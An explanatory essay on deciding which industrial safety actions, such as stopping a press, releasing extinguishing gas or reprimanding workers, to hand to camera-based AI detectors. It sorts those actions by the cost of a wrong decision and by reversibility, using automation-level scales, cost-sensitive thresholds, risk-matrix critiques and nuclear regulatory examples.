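# Classifying industrial safety decisions by consequence and reversibility to decide what to automate

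## What an industrial safety decision consists of

An industrial safety decision is a choice of how to respond to a sign of danger at a workplace, such as by warning someone, stopping a machine, evacuating a hall, recording what happened or letting work start again. Factories have long left parts of this decision to simple devices such as smoke detectors and pressure switches. Many sites now add cameras and AI models that have learned from example images to recognise a flame, a person lying on the floor or a head without a helmet. These sites need to decide which actions a machine may take alone and which should wait for a person.

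One way to decide what to automate is to sort safety actions by two properties. The consequence of error is the harm that a wrong action, or a wrong failure to act, would do. Reversibility is whether people can undo an action's effects, how fast, and with how much effort and expense. A buzzer that sounds for no reason irritates people for a moment, whereas carbon dioxide released into an occupied room to put out a fire can kill the people in it.

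Four applications account for much of the new equipment's use. Fire detection uses smoke, heat or flame sensors, and now also cameras, to find a fire while it is small. The response may be a message to the control room, an evacuation or the release of an extinguishing agent. Fall detection uses a camera or a body-worn sensor to identify a person who has collapsed or fallen from a height. It reports a fall after it has happened, so its main use is to bring help. Monitoring of personal protective equipment (PPE, such as helmets, goggles, gloves and harnesses) checks camera images for people who are not wearing it. The result may be a reminder to the worker at the gate or a record that a manager later uses against that worker. Restricted-zone monitoring detects people in places where a machine, a vehicle or a hanging load could hit them. It can lead to a warning, a locked gate or a stopped machine.

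### From sensing to record

Consider a worker carrying a box towards a running press, a machine that closes two heavy tools on a sheet of metal. A camera above the press takes images several times a second. Software scores each image for the presence of a person inside a marked area and reports a detection when the score passes a threshold. A detection is a finding that a hazard or a breach is present, and it does not determine the response. A person or a control program then chooses one. If the choice is to stop the press, a relay cuts the drive and a brake engages. The system then logs the time, the image and the response. The event has passed through sensing, detection, choice, action and record, and any of these steps can fail. For example, the relay may stick even though the software detected the worker correctly.

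A detection system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a detection when nothing is wrong, such as when the software mistakes a jacket on a hook for a person. A miss is a failure to detect a real hazard, such as a worker half hidden behind a pallet. If an engineer lowers the detection threshold, the system misses fewer people but stops more often for false alarms.

The same detection can lead to four different actions: a buzzer, a stop of the press, a message to the supervisor, or a disciplinary note in the worker's file. If the system mistook a jacket for a worker, the buzzer annoys people nearby, the stop loses some production and perhaps spoils a part, the supervisor walks over for nothing, and the note accuses somebody of something that never happened. If the system misses a real worker, the order of severity changes. Without the stop, the worker may lose a hand, while the missing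 note does no immediate harm. The camera, model, threshold and error rate are identical in all four cases, so they cannot explain why the consequences differ.

The note also requires someone to establish facts that the detection doesn't supply: who the person was, whether the rule applied, and whether a foreman had just told them to go there. Writing it is a legally consequential action, meaning one that changes a person's rights, duties or liability, and it can do so long after the press is running again.

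This is why we classify the action rather than the camera or the model. Christian Agrell, who directs the AI research programme at DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, takes a similar view in a Digi.no opinion piece, *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failure"). He thinks there is no clear answer to whether a given AI is safe, and that it is more useful to ask what can go wrong when it performs a particular task. In his view, safety depends on which tasks people give the model, how they test it, what limits they set and what happens when it makes a mistake. His example is an autonomous ship that misreads its surroundings and picks a course towards a collision. The rest of the system has to notice and intervene, through independent monitoring, fixed limits, a person who can overrule the AI, or an automatic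 mechanism. DNV has a commercial interest in such assessments, and Agrell offers no data, but the four responses to the jacket illustrate the same point.

Industry has long let machines act alone in one area, the automatic trip, in which an instrument triggers a shutdown without a person's approval. For example, a pressure sensor may close the feed to a chemical reactor. A trip is meant to bring the machine or process to a safe state, in which it does not endanger people. Stopping is often enough, but a crane that stops with a load above a walkway is not in a safe state, and neither is a press that stops with its tools closed on someone's arm.

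A safety function is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury, so engineers must demonstrate its reliability. Whether the camera at the press performs a safety function depends on what other protection is in place. If a light curtain (a row of beams that stops the press when something interrupts them) already protects the worker, the camera's buzzer is an extra, and its failure does not change the risk. If the site removes the light curtain and relies on the camera, the same software performs a safety function. The international standards IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 13849, for machinery control systems, grade safety functions by how dependable they must be. Neither standard ranks actions by consequence and reversibility alone. The method of sorting by those two properties draws on these standards, research on how people work with automation, and recent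 guidance on AI in industrial plants.

### Stages and levels of automation

The research part goes back largely to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. The model splits any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the press, these are the camera image, the score, the choice to stop, and the relay and brake. The model has no separate stage for the record, which matters little for a cockpit display but more for a system whose log may later be used as evidence against an employee.

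Designers can set the level of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine takes over, separately at each stage. A ten-step scale covers the stages of choosing and acting. Sheridan and Verplank first drew it up in 1978, and Shneiderman (2020) reprints it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* to criticise it. The right-hand column below applies the scale to one action, stopping the press.

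| Level | What the computer does | At the press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The operator watches the area and stops the press |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | A screen lists stop, slow down, warn and ignore |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | The screen lists stop and warn |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The screen recommends a stop |
| 5 | Executes the suggestion if a person approves | The press stops once the operator confirms |
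| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then executes | The press stops after a short delay unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Executes, then necessarily informs the person | The press stops and the operator gets a message |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | The press stops; the operator must open the log to learn why |
| 9 | Informs the person only if the computer so decides | The press stops; the software determines whether to report it |
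| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The press stops and the operator cannot override it |

At level 5, human approval, the action does not happen until a person agrees to it. At level 6, human veto, the machine acts unless a person stops it within a set time. If a worker approaches a running press while the operator is in the next room, the press keeps running under human approval but stops under human veto. Veto is therefore better for a stop, but approval is better for a restart, because an unattended veto would set the press moving with nobody watching. So it makes little sense to assign one level to the whole safety system. A site might reasonably run sensing and analysis with no human involvement, put the stop at level 7 and keep the restart at level 5.

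A person's involvement does not settle who made the decision, either. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* counts a decision as automated when an algorithm determines the outcome, but not when it only helps prepare or carry out the decision. It seems to be common for software to make the choice and a person only to carry it out. In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) report on a large survey of German workers, carried out to study digitalisation at work. In a substantial part of the automation they found, the system chose the action and a person performed it. The surveyed systems were information technology and production machines that give workers instructions, and most were not AI in a strict sense. The finding is still a reason not to assume that the person who presses a stop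 button made the decision to stop.

In the 2000 model, the main criteria for choosing a level of automation concern the person who works with it: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are the automation's reliability, the risks attached to the consequences of a decision or action, and the ease of integrating the system with others. Reversibility is not among these seven criteria. Sorting actions by consequence and reversibility puts the consequences of error first. That seems right for the press, because a crushed hand matters more than an operator's fading skill at spotting intruders. The human criteria also matter whenever the design asks a person to approve or veto an action, since a bored or overloaded supervisor is poor at catching errors.

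Shneiderman objects that the scale puts automation and human control on a single line, so more of one means less of the other. He prefers a separate axis for each, so that a design can score high on both. A press that stops by itself but leaves the operator an emergency stop, a clear display of the cause and sole authority over the restart fits his two axes better than any one row of the table. Sheridan himself, whom Shneiderman quotes, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The levels work well enough as a vocabulary for who does what, but they are much weaker for predicting how a control room will perform.

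Shneiderman also accepts that some tasks should be highly automated. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers have to act before a person could intervene, so he asks that they be designed extremely carefully, tested extensively and monitored in use. The relevant quantity is the time available, from the first detectable sign of danger to the last moment when someone could prevent the harm. A worker three metres from the press, walking at an ordinary pace, reaches it in about two seconds.

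### Where practitioners draw the line

People who build and sell industrial systems mostly accept automatic action, but they resist letting an AI model decide when to take it. The Finnish electronics outlet ETN reported on a panel about edge AI, which runs models on small devices close to the sensor instead of in a distant data centre. Tamas Daranyi, a product manager at the chip maker Silicon Labs, argued that AI relies on statistical inference and is never fully certain. For that reason, he said, engineers cannot build a safety-critical function such as anti-lock braking on it as they can on a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. Rudy Sengupta, who heads technology and AI at the automation company Emerson, would let AI gather and combine information, but in a safety-critical setting he would leave the final decision to a person or to precisely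 defined deterministic logic rather than to today's autonomous AI agents.

Anti-lock brakes appear on Shneiderman's list of things that must be automatic and on Daranyi's list of things that must not depend on AI. These positions are compatible because both men can accept a machine that acts alone, and Daranyi only adds that AI must not trigger the action. The practical reason for his condition is that engineers can validate a conventional algorithm with defined test cases, whereas a small language model may answer the same question differently at different times. Sengupta said that the industry is only now reaching the point where it must work out how to test such systems reliably. The argument is weaker for an image classifier with fixed settings, which returns the same score for the same image, but such a classifier is still hard to test because no two images of a factory floor are quite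 the same.

Another panellist, Joseph Notaro of the battery-monitoring firm Dukosi, described a battery system that automatically stops charging on the spot when a cell's voltage or temperature requires it. The report does not mention any panellist disputing this action. The moderator, Kate Underhill, raised the question of who is responsible for a wrong decision, which, according to the report, directly affects how much authority anyone can give the AI.

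CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from cybersecurity and security agencies in seven countries on using AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The version on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's site explains that the guidance concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents because these raise more complex safety and security problems than older statistical methods. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler, head of the security vendor Darktrace Federal, says the guidance urges caution about safety decisions that rely first on a language model, because such models are unpredictable and hard to explain.

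One proposed limit on automating industrial networks depends on reversibility. In a second report, ETN interviewed Timo Lindfors, who heads the network business of the IT company Advania. A faulty change to a production network can halt the plant or create a safety problem, and Lindfors holds that an AI must be able to reverse its own mistaken changes before it is allowed to make changes alone. Customers now ask first what the AI proposes, why, and at what risk, and then either make the change themselves or let the AI make it, which is level 5 on the scale. Some critical sites already require a second expert to check a change planned by a human colleague, and Lindfors wants comparable control over AI, including a plan, prepared in advance, for undoing each change. He expects companies to start with tasks whose effects they can contain, to automate the undoing as well, and to loosen the limits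 as they see that this works. Later, an AI might simulate a change before making it, and continuous monitoring might detect a faulty change and restore the network. Lindfors knows of no Finnish industrial site where AI alters the network without human approval. He is describing one supplier's market, but Advania's survey also found that AI has very little independent role in running such networks.

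Sengupta's and Lindfors's rules give different answers for the press. Under Sengupta's rule, the camera's model may advise, but only a person or a fixed circuit may stop the machine. Lindfors's rule would already allow the model to stop the press, because an operator can start it again within minutes, but not to restart it, because nobody can undo the injury if the tool closes on a hand. Counting false alarms and misses separately removes much of the disagreement. If the camera adds stops to those of a working light curtain, it can do harm mainly through false alarms, which interrupt production. If it replaces the light curtain, every miss can do harm, and Sengupta's demand for logic that engineers can test in full is hard to argue against.

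## The consequence of error

To account for false alarms and misses separately, an engineer has to estimate the consequences of taking each action when nothing is wrong and of not taking it when the danger is real. A single grade such as "high risk" combines the two.

The severity of a hazard differs from the consequence of a wrong decision, which is only the harm that the decision adds. A press that can crush a hand is a severe hazard, but if a working light curtain guards it, a miss by the camera adds almost no harm. If a fall detector overlooks a man who has broken his leg at the foot of a ladder, the added harm is the hour he lies there before someone finds him. Conversely, a smouldering waste bin is a small hazard, but releasing carbon dioxide into an occupied room to put it out could kill someone. A site that graded its actions by the hazard alone might require human approval for a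 harmless buzzer at the press and let software release the gas without it.

The two costs also often fall on different people.

| Action | If nothing is wrong | Who bears that cost | If the danger or breach is real and nobody acts | Who bears that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the press | Some lost production, perhaps a spoiled part | The firm | A crushed hand | The worker above all, then health services and the firm |
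| Call the fire brigade | A wasted journey, and a crew unavailable elsewhere | The public | A larger fire | Workers, the firm and neighbours |
| Reprimand a worker | A mark against someone who did nothing wrong | The worker | A breach without a response, which may recur | The worker and colleagues |

### When acting is worthwhile

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, given the alert. Call the cost of a false alarm C_fa and the cost of a miss C_miss, and assign zero cost to the two correct outcomes, which are acting on a real hazard and doing nothing when there is none. Acting is then a mistake only if the hazard is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the hazard is real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_fa is smaller than p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

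p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived the general rule, and *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* (Petrides and Verbeke, 2020) gives it in this shorter form. The threshold is 50% when the two costs are equal and falls as misses become more costly relative to false alarms. It can therefore be right to act on a danger that probably does not exist. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The costs need not be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness, but the costs of misses and false alarms must be in the same unit.

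Suppose, as an invented example, that a person is in the danger area in 1 of every 10,000 short video clips from the press. The detector catches 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other clips. In a million clips, it would flag 95 of the 100 real intrusions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless clips. Only about 0.9% of its 10,094 alerts would be real.

If a false stop costs 200 and a miss costs 2,000,000, the threshold is 200 / 2,000,200, or about 0.01%. The probability of an intruder after an alert is far above that, so stopping is right even though about 99 in 100 stops are unnecessary. On average, ignoring an alert would cost about 18,800, while stopping the press would cost about 198. Only about 1 in 200,000 clips without an alert contains an intruder, which is well below the threshold, so the press may keep running.

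Now suppose a manager wants the software to use the same alert to issue reprimands for entering the area. If a wrongful reprimand does as much harm as a missed one, the threshold is 50%, and an alert that is right 0.9% of the time cannot justify a reprimand.

The rule does not require an exact price for a hand. The detector produces about 105 false alerts for each real one, so acting on an alert is worthwhile whenever a miss costs more than about 105 times as much as a false alarm. If a false stop costs 200, the break-even cost of a miss is about 21,000. The 2,000,000 estimate could therefore be fifty times too high without changing the decision.

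### Whose costs count

*Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health*, from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, covers financial costs and human costs, such as lost quality of life. *Average cost of workplace accidents*, a NatWest Mentor article for employers that summarises these estimates, gives an average of about £10,000 per injury. If the invented figures were in pounds, an injury of that size would fall below the break-even point, so the case for stopping the press depends on a crushed hand being much worse than the average workplace injury.

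NatWest Mentor also reports who paid the £22.9 billion that work injuries and new work-related illnesses cost Britain in 2023/24. Individuals bore £13.4 billion, the government £5.2 billion and employers £4.3 billion, or just under a fifth. Illness accounts for most of the total, so the split may be different for machine accidents.

A firm that counts only its own costs will set the threshold for stopping the press too high. For example, if the line takes an hour to restart, a false stop might cost 5,000 instead of 200. If the firm counts the full cost of a miss, the threshold is 0.25%, and the alert still justifies a stop. If it counts only the 19% of that cost that it bears, the threshold rises to 1.3% and the press keeps running, even though the camera and the odds are the same.

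Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, allow for such differences. In their model, the threshold depends partly on the values that the system's designers, its operators or the organisation using it attach to the four possible outcomes. Designers and operators may disagree, although the worked example, an autonomous weapon, assumes at first that they agree. At the press, a software supplier may set a default threshold without bearing the consequences of either kind of error. A site should therefore ask whose values the threshold reflects before letting the machine act on it.

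### Getting the probability and the costs right

The p in the rule is a probability, but the score that camera software displays often is not. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the threshold requires calibrated estimates, whereas raw scores only rank cases. If a detector is calibrated, about 80% of the clips that score 0.8, for example, contain a person. Entering 0.0001 as the threshold in an uncalibrated detector does not apply the rule.

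The probability also depends on how common the hazard is. If a supplier tests the invented detector on clips of which half contain an intruder, about 99% of its alerts will be correct. At the press, where intruders are rare, the figure is 0.9%. During maintenance, when 1 clip in 100 might show someone in the area, it rises to 49%. A manager who has seen only the supplier's test could easily conclude that the alerts are good enough for reprimands. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the probability when the frequency of the hazard changes. The formula works only if real and harmless cases each look the same as before, which may not be true after a change in lighting or work clothes.

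Setting the cost of correct outcomes to zero can also lead to mistakes, because a justified stop interrupts production just as a false one does. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset for this kind of error. Its cost table lists a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The remedy is to measure every outcome from the same baseline and then subtract the cost of the correct outcome from the cost of the corresponding error.

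In another invented example, an oven may be overheating. Shutting it down costs 50,000 whether or not the alert is right, and a missed overheating costs 80,000 in repairs. A miss therefore costs only 30,000 more than a timely shutdown, which puts the threshold at 62.5%. Using the full 80,000 in the formula instead gives 38%. At a probability of 50%, that lower threshold would lead to a shutdown costing 50,000 to avoid an expected loss of 40,000. In the press example, the same correction makes no practical difference, because 200 is tiny next to 2,000,000.

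### Scoring failures on a packaging line

Engineers often lack the data for such a calculation and use scores instead. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a system can fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for how bad its effects are (severity), how often it happens (occurrence) and how unlikely people are to notice it before it does damage (detectability). The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

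Berezutskyi (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Safety*, used the method to examine an injury at an unnamed food plant. The plant's AI system identified products, checked the packaging and coordinated the mechanical arms on the packaging line. During scheduled maintenance, a worker entered the arms' working area without stopping the line. The system failed to detect the worker, who suffered a hand injury.

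| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system does not detect a worker | 9 | 6 | 5 | 270 | More training images; laser and thermal sensors |
| The AI has no link to the emergency systems | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 | Physical emergency stops; a link between the AI and the safety circuits |
| The AI modules lose contact with each other | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 | Procedures that bring the line to a safe state |

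Berezutskyi adapted the scores from values typical of international practice and describes them as expert judgments for a preliminary ranking. They are not accident frequencies from the plant. In his conclusions, he also assigns the same three numbers to different failures. For example, 192 becomes the score for misclassifying products. The study is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of this packaging line.

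It does show why a miss by the camera is only part of the problem. If the AI had no link to the emergency stop, even a perfect detector might not have saved the worker's hand, unless the ordinary control program could have halted the arms in time. A team that worked through the list in order would improve the camera first and might leave the line just as dangerous. The list also has no row for a false stop, although Berezutskyi mentions false triggers among the technical risks. That omission is understandable after an injury, but anyone deciding whether the AI should stop the line on its own needs to know the consequences of both a missed hazard and a false stop.

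Detectability should not lower the estimated severity of a miss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) asks whether the risk of a hazard is less severe just because we can detect it. An easily noticed fault may deserve a lower place on a repair list, but the worker still loses a hand if nobody notices it in time.

### What the scores can support

A more basic objection is that the method multiplies ordinal scores, which give an order but no distances. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. In a separate list of typical AI failures, Berezutskyi scores biased training at 6 × 5 × 6 = 180 and a lost connection to the sensors at 8 × 5 × 4 = 160, so the bias ranks above the lost connection. If each step on the severity scale doubled the harm, the lost connection would be four times as severe as the bias and would rank above it, even though the facts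 and the order of the severity scores would be the same.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox raised related objections to risk matrices, the coloured tables that combine a category for frequency with one for severity. He showed that a typical matrix may compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and unambiguously, and that it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When severe events are rare and mild ones common, as in most workplaces, the ranking can be worse than random.

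*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* describes Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the one-ounce spill would be rated negligible and the ten-pound spill marginal or even critical. The weekly leak therefore gets the higher overall rating, even though the hourly leak spills 840 ounces a week, or more than 52 pounds.

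The scores are also imprecise. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on risk assessment in IT security, describes scenarios whose scores multiply to the same product but whose underlying risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which risk priority numbers varied by an order of magnitude even among experienced assessors. With that much variation, the gap between Berezutskyi's 270 and 140 means little. He also treats any product above about 100 as a high priority, but Emert and colleagues consider such fixed cut-offs not generally defensible.

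Emert and colleagues still multiply the scores. They used 44 possible failures to compare each of three ways of checking a cancer patient's proton-beam treatment with the same workflow without those checks. They argue that the product can support comparisons if the team scores every version by the same rules and draws conclusions from the overall pattern, not from single rankings. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) defends the product more modestly, as a guide to where limited resources should go first rather than a measure of risk.

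There is some evidence that rough ranking can work. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's objection on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were generally rarer, the situation that worried Cox. The matrix still put the real infections in the right broad order, although its lowest category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. A clear reversal appeared only when the researchers added artificial cases from a curve fitted to their data. They recommend keeping such matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. The evidence is limited because all the real infections fell into the two lowest categories and the severity values were judgments.

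A rough ranking is enough to decide which fault on the packaging line to investigate first, but not whether an alert justifies a stop. That decision depends on the ratio between two costs, and ordinal scores contain no ratios. The costs in the threshold formula are often guesses too, but they have a unit, so anyone can check how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision.

### When trivial errors add up

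Repeated false alarms are harder to classify by consequence. Suppose the hypothetical detector only sounds a buzzer, and each false buzz has a harm of 1, for a moment's irritation. Each one alone is as harmless as any error in the factory, but the detector makes 9,999 of them in every million clips, and after enough of them people may start to ignore the buzzer.

If workers heed every buzz, the 95 correct ones prevent 95 accidents, worth 190 million at the earlier prices. If the false alarms lead them to ignore half of all buzzes, they lose protection worth 95 million. Each of the 9,999 false alarms then costs about 9,500 rather than the earlier 1. This raises the threshold from practically zero to about 0.5%, not far below the 0.9% of alerts that are real. If people ignore the buzzer entirely, it prevents no accidents and only irritates them. These figures are again invented, and how fast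 alarm overload makes people stop responding is an empirical question.

A risk matrix works badly in this case because, according to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users cannot add up the risks in it. No number of low risks makes a medium one, so each of a thousand false buzzes would still count as negligible, as each ounce of spilled fuel did. The threshold formula works better, but only if C_fa includes the later misses that a false alarm helps to cause, and nobody can see those misses by looking at one alert.

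False alarms can also undermine an automatic stop, even though it works without anyone heeding a warning. If a jacket triggers the camera and halts the press several times an hour, somebody may eventually switch the camera off, and then it misses every intruder. The site therefore has to estimate the consequences of false alarms from weeks of operation, including what people do to the system in that time.

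## Reversibility

The harm a wrong action does depends partly on what people can put right afterwards. Suppose a camera in a bakery mistakes an apron on the floor for a fallen worker and stops the oven conveyor. A supervisor picks up the apron and restarts the belt two minutes later, but the loaves in the oven have already burnt and the bakery has to bake replacements.

Undoing an action, such as by restarting a stopped conveyor, doesn't necessarily undo its effects. The difference is greater in an evacuation, where an all-clear brings everyone back to work within the hour but doesn't heal an ankle that someone broke on the stairs. Doing nothing can also have an irreversible effect, because an opportunity may be lost. A guard who ignores a smouldering bin can still call the fire brigade ten minutes later, but he has lost the chance to put the fire out with a bucket of water.

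The three cases differ in how far people can reverse them:

| Wrong choice | Can people reverse it? | How fast? | At what cost? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the oven conveyor | Yes | Minutes | A check of the belt and a new batch of loaves | Nothing important |
| Evacuating a hall | Yes | Perhaps an hour | Lost work | An injury on the stairs |
| Not calling the fire brigade | They can still call, but the delay is permanent | At once | A phone call | Whatever burned in the meantime |

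How quickly a decision can be reversed matters only relative to how quickly harm builds up. A two-minute stop ruins bread in an oven but does nothing to boxes of screws on a packing line.

Good records can make a decision's effects easier to reverse. Shneiderman gives the example of flash crashes, in which trading algorithms cause losses of billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs of the trades. He contrasts this with life-critical systems, which require rapid action and may have irreversible consequences. In a factory, an engineer can use a log of earlier settings to restore a control program, but records can't reverse an injury such as the loss of a hand.

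### Reversible injuries in machine safety

Machine designers already use reversibility to grade injuries. Engineers use the risk graph in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 to determine how dependable a protective function must be, on a scale from a for low risks to e for high ones. They judge how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether people could avoid the harm. *Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*, a poster from the safety controls maker Pilz, divides severity into two classes: S1 is a slight, normally reversible injury, and S2 is a serious, normally irreversible one, including death. *Safety engineering guidelines*, from the industrial drive maker Festo, gives the same two classes.

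The current edition of the standard dates from 2023. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, lists two significant changes to the annex on these judgments, and neither concerns severity. One gives designers more help in judging whether a person could avoid the harm, using factors such as how fast the dangerous situation arises.

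The severity classes describe the injury a machine could cause, but a rule for automation has to deal with actions. At the press, a crushed hand belongs in S2, while the stop that prevents it is over in minutes. Because the injury is irreversible, the graph leads to a more dependable protective function, not to human approval for the stop. Taking "irreversible" to mean "leave it to a person" would therefore lead to the wrong decision at the press.

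An engineer who uses reversibility in a rule for automation has to consider the lasting effects both of the system acting wrongly and of it wrongly failing to act. These effects depend on the circumstances, so a site can't label evacuation "reversible" once and apply the label everywhere. An evacuation on a dry afternoon will probably hurt nobody, but the same evacuation down an icy outside staircase may well injure someone.

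The graph also does not determine whether an AI model may provide the protection. According to DGUV, the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

### Why a reversible action might tolerate a worse decider

The argument for automating reversible actions first is that someone can correct mistakes in them. Every decider, human or machine, sometimes makes mistakes, but a corrected mistake does little harm. A site can therefore let less reliable deciders take reversible actions and reserve its most reliable deciders for irreversible ones. Timo Lindfors's rule for AI changes to production networks is based on this reasoning.

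People can only correct a mistake that they notice, so a reversible decision may not be reversed. Suppose that software monitors a cold store's compressor through a thermal camera and stops it when the motor seems to overheat. An operator can restart the compressor in ten minutes. If the software stops it wrongly on a Tuesday morning, somebody hears that it has gone quiet and restarts it, but if this happens on a Friday evening, the stock may have spoiled by the time anyone notices on Monday.

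The cost of a false alarm then has two parts:

C_fa = U + q × H

U is the cost of undoing the action, q is the probability that nobody notices in time, and H is the harm that follows if nobody does. If a restart costs 100, the stock is worth 40,000, and nobody notices in time in 5% of cases, a false stop costs U + qH = 100 + 0.05 × 40,000 = 2,100 on average. If a missed overheating costs 20,000 more than a timely stop, the compressor should be stopped when the probability of overheating exceeds 9.5%. Counting only the restart cost would put that threshold at 0.5%.

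The site may be able to fix this without changing the model. A simple temperature alarm that cuts q from 5% to 0.1% reduces the cost of a false stop to 140 and the threshold to 0.7%. The site can then accept many more false stops from the same software. These figures are invented, but they show why it makes sense to ask who would notice a wrong action, and when, before deciding how accurate the software must be.

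Misses are usually harder to notice than false alarms. People notice when a conveyor stops for no reason, but a conveyor that should have stopped looks like any other running conveyor until someone gets hurt. Reversibility therefore protects more against wrongful stops than against failures to act.

Even if people correct every error, the effects can add up. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, examined unnecessary starts of the safety injection system in pressurised water reactors. This system pumps cold water containing boron into the reactor after a serious loss of coolant. According to the NRC, an unnecessary injection puts thermal stress on the nozzles, and the operator must remove the boron before starting up again. A single injection is reversible, but the nozzles have a design limit for such thermal cycles, and at the rate of unnecessary injections at the time, plants might approach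 it sooner than projected. The NRC thought the number so far was probably not significant and treated the wear as an economic problem, because a plant that exceeded the limit would have to justify continued operation. It also raised the question of how repeated unnecessary injections affect operators' responses.

In a factory, the equivalent might be a brake that wears a little at each false stop. Restarting the machine reverses the stop but not the wear. An engineer who assesses each stop separately would classify them all as reversible, even though together they eventually wear out the brake.

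### The value of waiting

The argument also omits the option of not acting. Waiting often looks cautious because it leaves every other choice open. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. This benefit can be large when the action is irreversible and the information will come soon.

Suppose a sensor reports a fire in an empty warehouse, and there is a 30% chance that the fire is real. Releasing foam would put out any fire but ruin stock worth 100,000. An uncontrolled fire would cost 400,000. If the site had to make a final decision immediately, it should release the foam, because that would cost 100,000, while doing nothing would cost 0.3 × 400,000 = 120,000 on average.

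Now suppose that a second sensor can confirm within two minutes whether there is a fire, and that a real fire would do 50,000 of extra damage in that time. If the site waits, it uses the foam only on a real fire. The average cost is then 0.3 × (100,000 + 50,000) = 45,000, which is 55,000 less than releasing the foam at once. Waiting would still be much cheaper if the sensor missed one real fire in ten and that fire burned uncontrolled, because the average cost would rise only to 52,500.

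The result depends on how fast the fire grows. If two minutes' delay adds more than about 233,000 of damage, the site does better to release the foam immediately. With fast-burning packaging, for example, the extra damage might be 250,000. Waiting would then cost 105,000 on average, slightly more than acting at once, because the fire's irreversible damage would outweigh the savings from keeping the foam in the tank.

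A cheap, reversible action can make waiting worthwhile again. Suppose closing the fire doors costs 200 and slows the fire enough to cut the extra damage from 250,000 to 50,000. Closing the doors immediately and then waiting for the second sensor costs 45,200 on average, less than half the cost of releasing the foam at once. A machine could close the doors on a weak alert even if the same alert would not justify releasing the foam. These figures would not apply to carbon dioxide in a building that might be occupied.

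This example counts only property damage and assumes that the second sensor reports on time. If the wait is instead for a guard to walk across the site, nobody knows in advance whether it will take two minutes or ten. The value of waiting then depends on how reliably the guard arrives.

### Boron in boiling water reactors

Some American reactors start an emergency action automatically even though it is costly to reverse. Operators normally shut a reactor down quickly by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The shutdown system could fail just when a disturbance, such as a loss of the reactor's water supply, makes a shutdown necessary. According to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, in 1984, such an event could, under certain conditions, lead to severe core damage and a release of radioactivity.

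Boiling water reactors have a back-up system that injects a solution of boron, which also absorbs neutrons. Removing the boron afterwards takes work. Even in pressurised water reactors, which routinely have some boron in their cooling water, the operator has to clean up after an unnecessary injection. The task is presumably no easier in boiling water reactors, which normally run without boron.

The Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.62, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*) requires every boiling water reactor to have the back-up system. The system must be at least as effective as injecting 86 gallons a minute of a 13% solution into a vessel of a specified size. It must start automatically at plants that received a construction permit after 26 July 1984, and at older plants already built with an automatic start. At other older plants,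 an operator may still start it by hand.

The automatic start was contested. According to an NRC staff paper for the agency's commissioners, a group of electricity companies had petitioned for many of the changes in the final rule but had not proposed this one. A competing draft, the Hendrie Rule, did include it. Most of the electricity companies that commented would have preferred no rule.

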